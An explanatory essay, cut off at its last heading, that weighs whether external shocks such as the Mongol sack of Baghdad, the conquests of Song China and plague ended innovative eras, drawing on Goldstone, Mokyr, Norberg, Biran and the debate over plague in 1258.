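# Conquest, Plague and Other External Shocks as Causes of the End of Innovative Eras

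## What it takes to say that a shock ended an innovative era

Several of the most inventive societies in history ended, or seemed to end, in a catastrophe from outside. Mongol armies sacked Baghdad, the Abbasid capital and a great centre of science and translation, in 1258. By 1279 they had conquered the last of Song China, until then perhaps the richest and most inventive country in the world. The Black Death killed a large part of the population of Europe and the Middle East in the mid-fourteenth century, and plague struck Italy's cities hard again in the sixteenth and seventeenth. Historians of growth and technology are less sure than many popular writers that such disasters ended these innovative eras, since a society may have been declining for generations beforehand, or may have kept most of what it needed to recover. The question also matters today because research on artificial intelligence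 depends on a few laboratories, chip factories and sources of money, any of which could be hit by a war, a pandemic or a financial crash.

An external shock is a sudden harm whose cause lies outside the innovating community, such as an invasion, an epidemic or a crash. It is easy to show that a shock struck, but showing that it ended an innovative era requires showing that the era would otherwise have continued, which was unlikely for most of history.

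### Why bursts of growth were common, and brief

Such an era is usually called an "efflorescence", a term from the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone. In a Hoover Institution briefing, the classicist Josiah Ober quotes his definition: a fairly sharp and often unexpected rise in population and economic output, usually accompanied by political expansion, new institutions and cultural consolidation. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, Goldstone (2002) argued against the view that the West grew while everyone else stood still between crises. Medieval Europe, Golden Age Holland and Qing China all had spurts in which population, living standards, cities and techniques advanced together. None led to an industrial society, and he held that in each case income per head stopped climbing steeply within two or three generations.

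Goldstone came to this view partly by accident. *From Sociology and Economics to World History* (Goldstone, 2009) describes a small conference at Leiden in 1996, with papers on medieval Java, ancient Mesopotamia, Roman Egypt and early modern India and China, in which he could find almost no difference in how merchants worked. Roman landlords in Egypt, for example, used early readings of the Nile flood to vary their planting and time their sales, and were as calculating as anyone in sixteenth-century London. He concluded that all economies before about 1750 were of one kind, able to trade and plan very well but dependent on human labour and natural products. If economies were that similar everywhere, bursts of growth should occur in many places and stall at about the same level.

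Later income estimates by economic historians fit that expectation. In *Urbanization, Citizenship, and Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Goldstone tabulates income per head in international dollars, which adjust for price differences. The most commercial region of China had 1,706 in 1050 and 1,906 in 1700, north and central Italy had 1,872 in 1450, and the Netherlands had 1,877 in 1750. No figure in the table passes 2,000 until Britain in 1800. These estimates are rough. The Chinese series is a fixed multiple of an estimate for the whole country, and Goldstone cites two historians, Kent Deng and Patrick O'Brien, who regard such comparisons as fiction. He defends them by arguing that the alternatives, wages and skeletal heights, are worse.

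In *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2017) gives three reasons why growth had a ceiling. When incomes rose, population grew too and used up the gain. Most growth came from wider trade and better markets, where each further improvement yields less than the one before. And people did not know why their techniques worked, which Mokyr calls "iron-making without metallurgy", so progress depended on luck and slow tinkering. An era of invention could therefore fade without an invasion or a plague. Ober, writing for PBS, calls efflorescence "impermanent by definition".

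This makes it hard to blame an invasion for ending an innovative era, because the era was likely to fade at some point anyway and nobody can say when. Ober (2022), in *Economic Development in Antiquity*, estimates that consumption per head in the Greek world roughly doubled between 800 and 300 BCE. That growth was only about 0.15% a year, but it lasted five centuries, far longer than Goldstone's two or three generations. Since eras can vary this much in length, a shock may have cut off centuries of further work or only a few years.

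### Blows from outside, or closure from within

One argument for blaming outside shocks is that successful economies attracted people who wanted to rob them. Mokyr's examples include southern Germany, which grew strongly in the sixteenth century before the wars of the seventeenth devastated it, and Song China, whose wealth tempted a succession of well-armed peoples from the steppe and the northern forests. Growth that rests on trade is easy to undo because it needs safe roads and open ports. Mokyr also blames rulers and elites at home, who ended growth by confiscating fortunes, raising ruinous taxes and refusing to pay their debts. They did this most readily in wartime, when they had little reason to care about the future.

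In his account, the invaders came because of the prosperity. Such an invasion is still external in the relevant sense, since the inventors did not cause it by failing at their work. But its timing is less random than the arrival of a plague ship, because an era is most likely to draw an attack near its peak, when it would also be most likely to slow down by itself.

The historian of ideas Johan Norberg gives the best-known recent version of the opposite view. His *Peak Human* (2025) studies seven golden ages: Athens, Rome, the Abbasid caliphate, Song China, Renaissance Italy, the Dutch Republic and the English-speaking world since the Industrial Revolution. He attributes their success to openness to trade, migrants and strange ideas. His account of how they end starts from the historian D. S. L. Cardwell's observation, which Mokyr calls Cardwell's Law, that most societies stay technologically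 creative only for a short time. People who did well under the old arrangements always want to stop innovation because it threatens them. In an extract from the book, Reason's *How Civilizations Lose Their Spark—and How We Might Keep Ours* (2025), Norberg writes that "Outsiders can kill and destroy, but they can't kill curiosity and creativity," and he argues that fear explains why the opponents of innovation sometimes win. A frightened society, in his account, looks for scapegoats and protectors, imposes a single creed, and closes the channels through which a solution might have come.

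He goes through his evidence case by case in an interview, Human Progress' *The Pattern Behind History's Golden Ages*. Abbasid science, he says, had been in decline for some 200 years when the Mongols arrived. He blames the spread of state-run religious colleges, which paid scholars a salary only if they taught one approved version of Sunni Islam, and he says the number of scientific and technical texts began to fall in each area at about the time these colleges opened there. In China, the Mongol wars left the ideas, much of the technology, many trade routes and a great fleet intact. The Ming dynasty, which took power later, in the fourteenth century, let the ships rot, destroyed machinery and made foreign trade a capital crime. Italy's openness gave way to the struggle between Reformation and Counter-Reformation, and plague is not part of his explanation. In the Dutch Republic, the joint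 attack by France and England in 1672 set off a panic in which a mob lynched the former leader Johan de Witt, and hard-line Calvinists then purged the universities.

The evidence about the colleges is the most interesting of these because it compares places and dates rather than just pairing two events. If it holds up, it is hard to explain by an invasion that came later. Goldstone's later work also gives the closure story some support. He came to think that Asian societies narrowed their view of nature between about 1650 and 1750, just as Europeans were overturning theirs. But those dates are centuries after the Mongols, and they do little to support the claim that closure began under the early Ming.

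Norberg is less clear about excluding outside causes than his aphorisms suggest. A review published by Human Progress reports his lesson as being that a golden age's survival does not depend on anything external, such as a pandemic. Yet he admits in the extract that to fear nothing but fear would mean "underestimating armed raiders and bubonic plague", and Norberg (2025), in *Why Civilizations Flourish—and Fail*, says that the turn to orthodoxy often followed pandemics, natural disasters or wars. On that account, the shock sets off the later causes. If the French and English invasion caused the panic that led to the purges, then it helped to end Dutch openness through them. In the interview, Norberg says that Baghdad declined from within, but he remarks near the end that its fall finished off so much philosophy and engineering in the Arab world that later people had to rediscover it. Both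 statements could be true, but the second implies that the Mongols did a good deal of the damage.

In *Messy versus Tidy* (2026), a review in the Dublin Review of Books, the economist Paul Seabright complains that the book is too neat. Athens lost a war to Sparta, and Rome and Song China lost to horsemen from the steppe, so at least three of the seven eras had a capable enemy. He compares the thesis to explaining a champion football team's success by saying it found a great way to score goals, and its later defeats by saying it stopped scoring them. The complaint is fair, because unless closure can be dated and measured separately from decline, saying that these societies closed comes close to restating that they declined.

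### Four tests

The two accounts do predict different things, and four questions help to tell them apart. No single answer settles a case.

A shock cannot have started a decline that began before it, but the date of a decline depends on what is measured. On Norberg's account, the Dutch golden age broke with the invasion of 1672. In Goldstone's table, Dutch income per head kept rising for a generation or more after the invasion and then flattened, going from 1,671 in 1650 to 1,849 in 1700 and 1,877 in 1750. Someone who counts freethinking professors will therefore put the turning point in a different century from someone who measures income. Income per head is especially misleading after an epidemic. The British figure jumps from 724 in 1300 to 1,100 in 1350, with the Black Death in between, and the obvious reason is that fewer people were sharing the same land. Even when decline came first,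 a shock can still matter, because it can remove a weakened city's chance of recovering. Such recoveries do happen. On Ober's figures, Greece had recovered from the collapse of its Bronze Age civilization by about 800 BCE.

One test is whether the shock destroyed something the work needed, such as people, books, instruments, customers or a patron's money. The answer depends on how the knowledge was stored. Codified knowledge is written down well enough for a stranger to use, like a recipe for bread. Tacit knowledge passes mainly from person to person through practice, like a baker's sense that the dough needs another ten minutes on a damp morning. Fire threatens codified knowledge only where copies are few. Disease leaves books intact but can wipe out tacit knowledge, especially when few places hold the skill. Norberg in effect argues that the Mongol conquest of China fails this test, because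 ideas, machines, trade routes and ships survived it. His argument is reasonable but incomplete, since he does not say how many of the people who knew how to build and run these things were left.

One test is whether comparable places that escaped the shock fared better. Mokyr's example is the Low Countries. The southern Netherlands reached new heights of prosperity in the first half of the sixteenth century, before Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes ruined them. The neighbouring Dutch Republic escaped, largely through good luck and land that was easier to defend, and went on to its golden age. Because luck played a large part in which one escaped, the comparison is close to a natural experiment. But northern growth ended too, in the eighteenth century, under war debts, hostile trade policies abroad and self-serving elites at home. So the war explains why the south fell when it did, and perhaps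 deprived it of a century or more of growth, but it does not explain why growth in the region ended at all. Norberg also notes that immigrant artisans built up the Dutch textile industry. To the extent that they came from the ruined south, the north gained from the same shock, and the gap between the two overstates what the region as a whole lost. Good comparisons are hard to find when a shock strikes almost everywhere at once, as the Black Death did.

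To judge whether a shock ended an innovative era, we need to know whether the work later resumed or moved elsewhere. Suppose a flood wrecks a bakery. If the baker reopens in spring, the flood has caused an interruption. If she opens a shop in the next town and bakes the same loaf there, it has caused a relocation, which takes the bakery from the street but does little harm to the craft. If she gives up without having trained anyone, and nobody makes that loaf again for generations, it has caused a termination. The Dutch case looks like a relocation, at least in part. Norberg argues that William of Orange brought Dutch ideas about property, free trade and limits on royal power to England when he invaded in 1688, and that these ideas contributed to what became the Industrial Revolution. He points to Rome as a termination, because its collapse caused Europe to lose the knowledge of how to build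 aqueducts.

Whether a shock ended an innovative era depends on the unit being considered, such as a city or a whole science. If a city loses its astronomers for good but astronomy continues 500 miles away, the era has ended for the city, while the science has only moved. Much of the disagreement about famous catastrophes seems to come from people talking about different units.

Together, the answers sort most cases. The claim that a shock ended an era is strongest where the work was healthy until the shock, lost something it could not replace, continued in similar places that the shock missed, and neither revived nor moved elsewhere. Norberg's account fits best where the people, books and tools survived and a later government suppressed their use. Many cases will fall in between, with a shock that did real harm to something already weak. The choice of which cases to discuss is also biased,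 because a golden age that ends in catastrophe makes a much better story than one that suffers a terrible shock and continues. Seabright cites the philosopher Alex Rosenberg's warning that narrative history is both misleading and addictive.

The main historical cases are these:

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1127 | Kaifeng, northern China | The Jurchen, a people from Manchuria, capture the Song capital |
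| 1258 | Baghdad | The Mongols sack the Abbasid capital |
| 1276–79 | Hangzhou and southern China | The Mongols take the second Song capital and defeat the last Song forces |
| 1346–53 | Europe, the Middle East and North Africa | The Black Death |
| 1575–77 | Venice, Milan and other Italian cities | Plague |
| 1629–31 | Northern Italy and Tuscany | Plague |
| 1656–57 | Naples, Rome and Genoa | Plague |

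## Baghdad in 1258: the destruction of a capital and its libraries

The sack of Baghdad is probably the most famous invasion said to have ended an age of science. The Abbasid caliphs founded the city in 762, and for centuries scholars came there from all over the Islamic world to translate Greek, Persian and Indian works and to write their own. The caliphs had lost most of their empire long before 1258. The Buyids, a dynasty from Iran, had occupied Baghdad in 945, and the Seljuk Turks had taken it in 1055. But Baghdad was still one of the world's great cities, and the caliph al-Nasir, who ruled from 1180 to 1225, had won back some of his family's power.

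In 1253 Hulegu, a grandson of Genghis Khan, set out from Mongolia with an army that modern historians estimate at between 138,000 and 300,000 men. He demanded that the caliph al-Musta'sim submit, and the caliph answered with insults. In January 1258 the Mongols broke the dykes of a canal, flooded the camp of the caliph's field army and routed the survivors the next morning. They then surrounded Baghdad with a palisade and a ditch, closed the river with floating bridges, and began battering the walls at the end of the month. The caliph surrendered on 10 February. The looting began three days later and lasted about a week. Hulegu then executed the caliph, his family and his court.

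The Mongols told scholars, Christians, descendants of the Prophet and merchants who traded with them to mark their doors so that soldiers would spare them. It is hard to know how well the soldiers obeyed, but a conqueror who wants scholars alive should do less damage to tacit knowledge than an epidemic.

The recorded death tolls vary too much to show how many people died. *Plague and the Mongol conquest of Baghdad (1258)?* (Brack, Biran and Amitai, 2024) compares the figures in the Arabic chronicles. An anonymous Baghdad chronicler, who wrote close to the events, reported more than 800,000 dead. Ibn Shakir al-Kutubi, who died in 1363, summarized the same passage but gave 1,800,000. Ibn Kathir, who died in 1373, listed 300,000, 1,800,000 and 2,000,000 as rival claims. Al-Dhahabi, who died in 1348, gave 300,000, which Brack and colleagues consider "not an unrealistic number". Modern accounts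 disagree on whether Hulegu's own figure, in a letter to Louis IX of France, was 200,000 or two million. Hulegu had a motive to exaggerate, because a terrible reputation made the next city more likely to surrender.

### The black river and the House of Wisdom

In the familiar story, the Mongols threw so many books into the Tigris that the water ran black with ink. In a much-repeated version by Qutb al-Din al-Nahrawali, a historian writing about 300 years later, the books formed a bridge strong enough to carry a man on horseback. The historian Michal Biran regards the image as a literary convention for showing how barbarous the Mongols were.

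The Baghdad chronicler, who was much closer to the sack, described mounds of bodies in the alleys and survivors who sniffed onions to cover the smell. In the passage that Brack and colleagues translate, he also recorded that people from Hilla, Kufa and Sib, all in southern Iraq, brought food to the starving city and took precious books, inlaid copperware and furniture in exchange. Many of them grew rich. The books were probably not lost to scholarship, since their new owners had good reason to keep them dry and sell them.

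Popular accounts also say that the Mongols destroyed the House of Wisdom, described as a great academy where scholars translated ancient science. There was a palace library of roughly that name, and the caliph al-Ma'mun (r. 813–833) spent heavily on scholars and on Baghdad's first observatories. But some historians now argue that nineteenth- and twentieth-century Orientalists largely invented the university-like academy, with its departments and organized debates, by mistranslating their sources and reading modern institutions into them. Even in the traditional account, the House had declined by the 860s, under a caliph with little interest in science.

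That leaves about 400 years between its best days and the Mongol conquest. In that time, scholars had copied the important translations and carried them to other cities, and translators had also worked in Damascus and Cairo. Burning Baghdad's copy of a Greek medical book would not have deprived readers in Cairo of the text. The books most at risk were recent ones, which few people had yet copied, and rare ones that only a palace or a rich collector owned.

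### The libraries under Mongol rule

Biran tested the claim that the loss of the libraries brought on the decline of Muslim civilization in *Libraries, books, and transmission of knowledge in Ilkhanid Baghdad* (2019). The Ilkhanate, the Mongol state that Hulegu founded in Iran and Iraq, ruled Baghdad until the 1330s. Biran used Arabic biographical dictionaries (collections of short lives of scholars), book lists and samāʿ records rather than relying on chroniclers' accounts of the sack. She read the dictionaries for evidence of who taught, who studied and what the libraries were for. A samāʿ record is a note, often in the manuscript itself, of who was present when a teacher or pupil read a text aloud. A note dated in Baghdad in the 1270s therefore shows that the book, the teacher and the class were all there more than a decade after the sack.

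She found a thriving intellectual community. The large libraries had reopened for teaching within two years of the siege. She also credits the Mongols with invigorating local scholarship, contrary to their usual reputation. Hulegu ordered his officials to rebuild the city and reopen its markets before he left in March 1258. He put the Persian astronomer Nasir al-Din al-Tusi in charge of the religious endowments, properties whose income paid for mosques, colleges and libraries. These endowments probably mattered more than any single collection of books, because their income could be used to buy or copy books that had been lost.

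*The Mongols' Baghdad* (De Nicola and Löhr, 2025), an edited volume of manuscript studies, also challenges the story of cultural decline. Its contributors work on legal, medical, astronomical, literary and theological texts. One follows the continuity of legal scholarship across the conquest, and another examines the resilience of networks of theologians. Two more use layers of readers' marginal notes in particular manuscripts, one to trace how much was destroyed and how much continued, and the other to map the circle of scholars who kept scientific traditions going.

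The samāʿ records were most common in the study of the Prophet's sayings, where it mattered who had heard a text from whom, so they are much better evidence of religious learning than of science. A city could also have busy libraries and full classes while producing little that was new. Biran's findings are therefore strong evidence against the idea that the Mongols wiped out Baghdad's books and readers, but weaker evidence that the city was still inventive before or after 1258.

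### Maragha, Damascus, Cairo and Samarkand

The best astronomy of the following decades was done under the Mongols, about 300 miles north of Baghdad. Al-Tusi was living at Alamut, a fortress of the Ismailis (the sect often called the Assassins), when Hulegu captured it in 1256. He became Hulegu's adviser. When another astronomer warned that anyone who attacked Baghdad would lose his kingdom, al-Tusi said the only consequence would be Hulegu ruling in the caliph's place. In 1259, work began on an observatory for al-Tusi at Maragha, in north-western Iran, with money from the endowments.

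Many of the books at the Maragha observatory may well have come from Baghdad and other conquered cities. The popular claim that al-Tusi rescued 400,000 manuscripts from Baghdad and took them to Maragha before the siege does not fit the dates, since the observatory did not yet exist, and the figure is about as reliable as the death tolls. The observatory had a large library, a workshop for making metal instruments, and living quarters. Mu'ayyad al-Din al-Urdi came from Damascus to build the instruments, and a Chinese astronomer worked there too. After 12 years its astronomers completed new tables for predicting the positions of the planets.

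The device now called the Tusi couple is a good example of this group's originality. Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer whose system al-Tusi inherited, had accounted for the uneven speeds of the planets by having a circle turn steadily around a point that was not its own centre. This gave good predictions, but astronomers believed that the heavens were made of solid spheres, which cannot turn that way. To get the same results from spheres that turned evenly about their own centres, al-Tusi needed a way to make a point move back and forth along a straight line using only circles.

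A small circle sits inside a large circle twice as wide and touches it at one point, which is marked on the small circle. The small circle then rolls around the inside of the large one without slipping. Its centre travels around the centre of the large circle, while the small circle spins at the same rate in the opposite direction.

If the small circle has radius r and we measure positions from the centre of the large circle, the small circle's centre is at (r cos θ, r sin θ) after travelling through an angle θ. Because of the opposite spin, the marked point lies a further (r cos θ, −r sin θ) from there. When we add the two, the vertical parts cancel and the marked point is at (2r cos θ, 0). It therefore slides along a straight line from one side of the large circle to the other and back, once per revolution. Al-Tusi could come very close to Ptolemy's predictions without the off-centre point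 by moving part of a planet's model in and out this way.

Copernicus used the same device in 1543, and historians still argue over whether he learned of it, directly or indirectly, from these astronomers. Al-Tusi had worked out an early version in the 1240s, while he was with the Ismailis, so the idea did not come from Baghdad. By the thirteenth century, mathematical astronomy was dispersed enough that a mountain fortress in Iran could support first-rate work, so the destruction of one capital could not end it.

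Damascus and Cairo also had their own scholars. The physician Ibn al-Nafis, who was from Damascus and worked in Egypt, wrote a medical commentary in 1242 and lived for 30 years after Baghdad fell. In the fourteenth century Ibn al-Shatir, a timekeeper at the great mosque of Damascus, built new planetary models that solved the same problem as al-Tusi's. A member of the Abbasid family also reached Cairo, where the Mamluks, the soldier-rulers of Egypt, installed him as caliph but kept power for themselves.

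Maragha depended heavily on its patrons. More than 100 astronomers worked there over some 50 years, and it was the first observatory to outlive its founder. But it lost support after the deaths of Hulegu in 1265 and his son Abaqa in 1282, and it was inactive by the early fourteenth century. The Timurid prince Ulugh Beg built the next observatory on the same scale at Samarkand in the 1420s, partly on Maragha's model. His grandfather Timur, the Central Asian conqueror, had made the city his capital. According to Behzadi and Radad, Timur's campaigns terrorized vast regions and also brought books, scholars and artisans to Samarkand. Observational astronomy on this scale therefore stopped for about a century, but the cause was the loss of Mongol money, two generations after the sack.

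### Was science already in decline?

The economic historian Eric Chaney has collected evidence relevant to Norberg's claim that Abbasid science had been fading for some 200 years before the Mongols came. He sorted works from the medieval Islamic world by subject and found that the share on scientific topics was already falling before 1258. He blames the growing political power of religious leaders, who shaped the new institutions of learning to serve their own interests. If he is right about the dates, the Mongols cannot have started the decline.

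This measure needs careful interpretation because the share can fall while the number of scientific works rises. If scholars write 100 works in one century, 30 of them scientific, and 200 in the next, 40 of them scientific, the share drops from 30% to 20% even though the number of scientific works grows by a third. Religious colleges trained many people to write about law and theology, so some of the fall could reflect a boom in those subjects.

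Survival is a subtler problem, because nobody can count a work that has left neither a copy nor a title. An astronomy book from 900 had more than three centuries to reach other cities before the sack, while one from 1240 might have existed only in Baghdad. If the Mongols destroyed newer books while copies of older ones survived elsewhere, output would appear to fall in the decades before 1258 even if it had not. This could not explain a fall that began in the eleventh or twelfth century, or one that also appears in Egypt and other lands the Mongols never held, so the regional figures are more informative than the total.

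Counting works also gives a school primer the same weight as a treatise presenting the Tusi couple. Some of the most original astronomy in the Islamic world came after the share of scientific works had begun to fall. Chaney's data make it hard to believe that a thriving scientific culture suddenly stopped in 1258, but they do not show that it had little left to contribute.

### Was there plague as well?

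Disease certainly killed many people in Baghdad that year. In 2021 the historians Nahyan Fancy and Monica Green argued that some of it may have been plague, which caused the Black Death 90 years later. They think the Mongols unknowingly carried the plague bacterium from the Tian Shan mountains of Central Asia, probably with rats and fleas in their grain. If so, even a city that surrendered in time, or one whose scholars the Mongols wanted to protect, could have lost many of its skilled people.

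Brack and colleagues responded by re-examining the texts, and much of the dispute concerns three passages. One is in a Persian chronicle, *Mongol News*, attributed to Qutb al-Din al-Shirazi, an astronomer who worked at Maragha. In the translation Green used, the passage is "Pestilence struck and many people died", and the timing is unclear. In Brack and colleagues' translation, the epidemic began before the Mongol army arrived. Country people had crowded into Baghdad for safety, food had run short, and so many died that the residents gave up on burials and threw bodies into the Tigris.

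Another passage, by Bar Hebraeus, a churchman and physician who wrote in Syriac, mentions famine and pestilence from Iraq to Anatolia. It comes just after his account of a Kurdish rebellion that other writers date to 1261–62, so Brack and colleagues place this pestilence three or four years after the sack. In the last passage, the anonymous Baghdad chronicler blames the survivors' sickness on the stench of corpses and on foul water. Brack and colleagues see no need to add plague as a cause, and they ask why the traders who came to exchange food for books did not seem to catch it.

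Green and Fancy (2025) replied in *Plague history, Mongol history, and the processes of focalisation* that the timing does not settle anything, because the Mongols had placed grain along their route in advance and infected rats could have reached the region by 1257. Rats and fleas can also cross a siege line. Since bubonic plague usually spreads through fleas, visiting traders could have escaped it.

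They rely more on Damascus, where the prince al-Nasir Dawud died about three months after Baghdad fell. Most chroniclers called the sickness of 1258 *wabāʾ*, which can mean any epidemic. Ibn Wasil, who lived through it in Egypt, also used *ṭāʿūn*, the specific word for plague. Brack and colleagues trace every later use of *ṭāʿūn* for this outbreak to him. They suggest that he may have chosen the word to give the prince a martyr's death, since Islamic tradition honours those who die of plague. Ibn Wasil himself had a fever with about three days of coughing, an illness that most people survived and that sounds more like influenza. Green and Fancy respond that the prince had a stabbing pain in his left side and then, in their translation, a pain in his right armpit, where his carers confirmed a swelling typical of plague.

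Ancient DNA could decide the matter, but there is hardly any from this region and period. Brack and colleagues cite bacteria from graves of 1338–39 in Kyrgyzstan as evidence that the Black Death's lineage emerged in the fourteenth century. Green and Fancy dispute this, partly because a genome from Bavaria appears to be older in evolutionary terms, although its grave could date from any time between 1292 and 1392. They acknowledge that there is still no genetic "smoking gun" for a new strain in western Asia in the 1250s.

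Brack and colleagues have the stronger case about Baghdad itself. Crowding, hunger and rotting bodies are enough to explain the deaths, and none of the writers in the dispute describes plague symptoms in the city. The prince's death is harder to dismiss, but it is a single case from another city. Whatever the disease was, it began killing people in Baghdad before the Mongols broke in and kept killing survivors after the looting stopped.

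### What Baghdad lost for good

The claim that the Mongols ended an innovative era does poorly on the four tests for science as a whole and better for the city. Baghdad's science had probably been losing ground before 1258, though Chaney's share measures the decline only roughly. The sack killed an unknown number of people and destroyed an unknown number of books, and the most important loss for scholars was the caliph's court, which had paid for much of their work. But the Mongols deliberately spared many scholars, took over the endowments and became patrons themselves.

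Cairo, which the Mongols never ruled, is a less clear comparison because it gained a caliph and some prestige from Baghdad's fall. It therefore does not show what Baghdad would have been like without the Mongols, though if science faded in Cairo as well, the decline there must have had some other cause. Maragha is more informative because it lay inside the conquered territory and still produced some of the best astronomy of the century. Baghdad's libraries were interrupted for about two years, while astronomy moved north to Maragha.

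Baghdad prospered under the Mongols, but it became a provincial city as power and patronage moved to Maragha and then to Tabriz, the later Ilkhanid capital. The sack of 1258 was not the only cause of this loss of rank. Biran attributes the city's lasting marginalization to later sieges, by Timur in 1393 and 1401 and by the Ottomans in 1534. Baghdad had reopened its libraries within two years of the first sack, and it might have regained its position if it had been left in peace.

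Books whose only copy was in Baghdad are also lost. Historians can sometimes find a title in an old list or a quotation in another work, but they cannot estimate how many such books there were or what anyone would have done with them.

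## Song China: conquest by the Jurchen and the Mongols

Song China lost two capitals to invaders, about 150 years apart. The Jurchen took Kaifeng in 1127 and kept the north. The dynasty survived in the south and set up a new court at Hangzhou, which surrendered to the Mongols in 1276. The two conquests did very different kinds of damage, though popular accounts tend to merge them into a single event that ended the age of movable type, gunpowder weapons and the magnetic compass.

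### Two conquests, 150 years apart

The Jurchen had founded their own dynasty, the Jin, in 1115. At Kaifeng they captured the emperor and his father, and they marched thousands of courtiers and craftsmen north, along with books and astronomical instruments. The Kaifeng area was rich, with income per head a little more than twice the national average in about 1080, according to VoxChina, which draws on Broadberry and Guan's *Regional variation of GDP per head within China, 1080-1850*. The estimate is based on the share of the area's people who lived in towns, which was more than three times the average, so it is only a rough guide to how much of the country's skill was concentrated there.

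However, most Chinese already lived in the south, which had its own printers, shipyards and porcelain kilns. One of the emperor's brothers escaped and restored the dynasty there, and many officials and wealthy families followed him. Kaifeng never recovered its place as the centre of Chinese learning, but the Song state survived the conquest largely by moving south.

The Mongols invaded the Jin empire in 1211 and took its capital, on the site of modern Beijing, in 1215. They captured Kaifeng in 1233 and destroyed the Jin the next year. Their war against the Southern Song then lasted more than 40 years. By the end of it, their ruler was Kublai Khan, Hulegu's brother. He had given his dynasty a Chinese name, the Yuan, and wanted a rich south that he could tax. Hangzhou surrendered before the Mongols stormed it, and Kublai's general Bayan kept his troops from sacking it. The last Song loyalists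 lost a sea battle in 1279.

### What the tax registers can tell us

Chinese officials counted households in order to tax them, and the dynastic histories preserve some of their totals:

| Region | Before the Mongol conquest | Under Mongol rule, 1291 |
|---|---|---|
| North | 7.7 to 8.4 million households (1207) | About 2.0 million |
| South | 12.7 million households (1223) | About 11.4 million |

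Taken at face value, the figures show that the north lost about three-quarters of its households and the south a tenth, though some of the missing northerners may have been alive but uncounted. *China under the Mongols*, a set of university lecture notes, puts the population of all China at 120 million in 1200, 70 million in 1290 and 60 million in 1393. It lists murder and plunder, undercounting, and the Mongols' appanages in the north as explanations for the fall. An appanage was a grant of households to a prince or general, who collected dues from them for himself and had little reason to report them to the emperor's officials.

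There are other reasons to distrust these figures. The southern register of 1223 has just over two people per household, which cannot be right, while the northern one of 1207 has about six. Historians therefore usually ignore the head counts and multiply the number of households by an assumed family size. *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (2017), by the economic historians Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li, uses population estimates for the years before 1120 that assume 5.4 people per household. Kent Deng prefers 5.77, which would make the population 7% larger. Broadberry, Guan and Li trust the peacetime counts because taxes were low and neighbours shared the punishment for evasion, but neither condition is likely to have held in the north after the Mongols arrived. The regional boundaries of 1291 also differ from the earlier ones, and a family that fled south appears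 as a loss in the north and a gain in the south.

Even so, the difference between north and south is too large to be explained by poor record-keeping. Even if the Mongols' officials missed half of the northern households, the north had only about half as many as in 1207. Losses on that scale can eliminate whole workshops and the people who might have trained replacements. The south fared far better, except in Sichuan, where most households disappeared from the registers during decades of fighting.

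### Su Song's clock

The astronomical clock of the statesman Su Song is the best candidate for a technique that conquest destroyed. He began designing it in 1086 for the Song emperor, whose astronomers needed the positions of the sun, moon and stars to draw up the calendar and read omens. Han Gonglian, a minor official with a gift for mathematics, worked out much of the design. The finished tower in Kaifeng was nearly 12 metres high (Fu, Long and Li 2024, *Su Song*). An armillary sphere, a nest of bronze rings for sighting stars, stood at the top. A globe inside showed the turning sky, and figurines showed and sounded the hours and quarter-hours (University of Oxford, *Astronomical Clock of Su Song (1020-1101)*).

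One waterwheel drove all of this. An ordinary waterwheel turns too fast and too unevenly to keep time, so Su Song made his stop and start. The wheel carried 36 scoops, according to Revolution's *Past Masters*. A lock held the wheel still and a counterweighted lever held up one scoop while water ran into it from a tank at a steady rate. Once the water outweighed the counterweight, the scoop tipped the lever, which pulled a chain and lifted the lock. The wheel then advanced one scoop, the lock dropped back into place, and the next scoop began to fill.

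If a scoop tips after receiving a volume of water V, and water flows in at a rate Q, each step takes a time V/Q. In the reconstruction by the British scholar John Combridge, who built a working model, a step took 24 seconds, so the 36 steps of a full turn took 14.4 minutes, a hundredth of a day and a standard Chinese unit of time. The clock's accuracy depended almost entirely on the flow of water. If silt in a pipe cut the flow by 1%, the clock would lose about 14 minutes a day. Somebody had to notice and correct such faults, and the skill to do this is mostly tacit.

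The skill of building such clocks had already been lost in peacetime. *Reconstruction designs of an early Chinese astronomical clock* (Hwang, Lin and Yan, 2021) traces waterwheels of this kind to the eighth century, when the monk Yixing and his colleague Liang Lingzan built a water-powered celestial globe. Zhang Sixun built another great clock for the Song court in 979. Su Song reported that after Zhang died, its ropes and machinery broke and nobody understood the design.

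Su Song's clock ran in Kaifeng until the Jurchen came, although rival factions at court disliked it, as they did anything his faction had sponsored. Sources disagree about what happened next. In the usual version, given by INCOIS's *The water clock of 1088* and the watch magazine Revolution, the Jurchen took the clock apart, carted it to Beijing and could not put it back together. According to *An Instrument to Interpret the "Will of Heaven"*, they did reassemble it, and it ran there for some years.

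None of these is a specialist work. The official history of the Jin, which scholars at the Mongol court compiled in the 1340s, is closer to the events and gives a more complicated account. In it, the Jurchen carted the instruments to Beijing, where the wheels, bells, drums and water tanks eventually fell into ruin. The bronze sphere went to the observatory, where astronomers had to shift its sighting tube by about four degrees because Beijing is further north than Kaifeng. A storm threw the sphere off its platform in 1195, and they repaired it. When the Jin court fled from the Mongols in 1214, it left the sphere behind because it was too hard to move. The passage does not mention a failed attempt to reassemble the clock, so the popular story may be an embellishment. However, the passage also does not show that the clock ever ran in Beijing.

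The southern court had Su Song's illustrated treatise and wanted a clock of its own. According to INCOIS, the emperor asked Su Song's son, Su Xie, to build one, but Su Xie found that key sections of the treatise were missing. The philosopher Zhu Xi, who studied it later in the twelfth century, complained that it was incomplete at the most essential point. He suspected that the makers had kept that part secret, though they may have thought it too obvious to write down. By then Su Song had been dead for decades, and craftsmen who might have filled the gap had died or gone north as captives.

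Engineers have since worked from the same treatise. There is a full-scale replica in Xiamen, in south-eastern China, and Revolution describes a working one at a clock museum in Suwa, Japan. Modern builders already understand gears, levers and the flow of water well, so they can work out what Su Song did not write. Whether his treatise counts as codified knowledge therefore depends on how much the reader already knows.

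The Jurchen conquest probably ended Su Song's design, though it depended on so few people that it might have died out within a generation anyway. People continued to make elaborate water clocks after the conquest. The engineer Guo Shoujing built one with moving figures for Kublai's palace. When the first Ming emperor took over from the Mongols in 1368, his astronomers presented him with a crystal water clock whose wooden figures struck gongs and drums at the right times, but he smashed it because he thought it was useless.

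### Algebra during the wars

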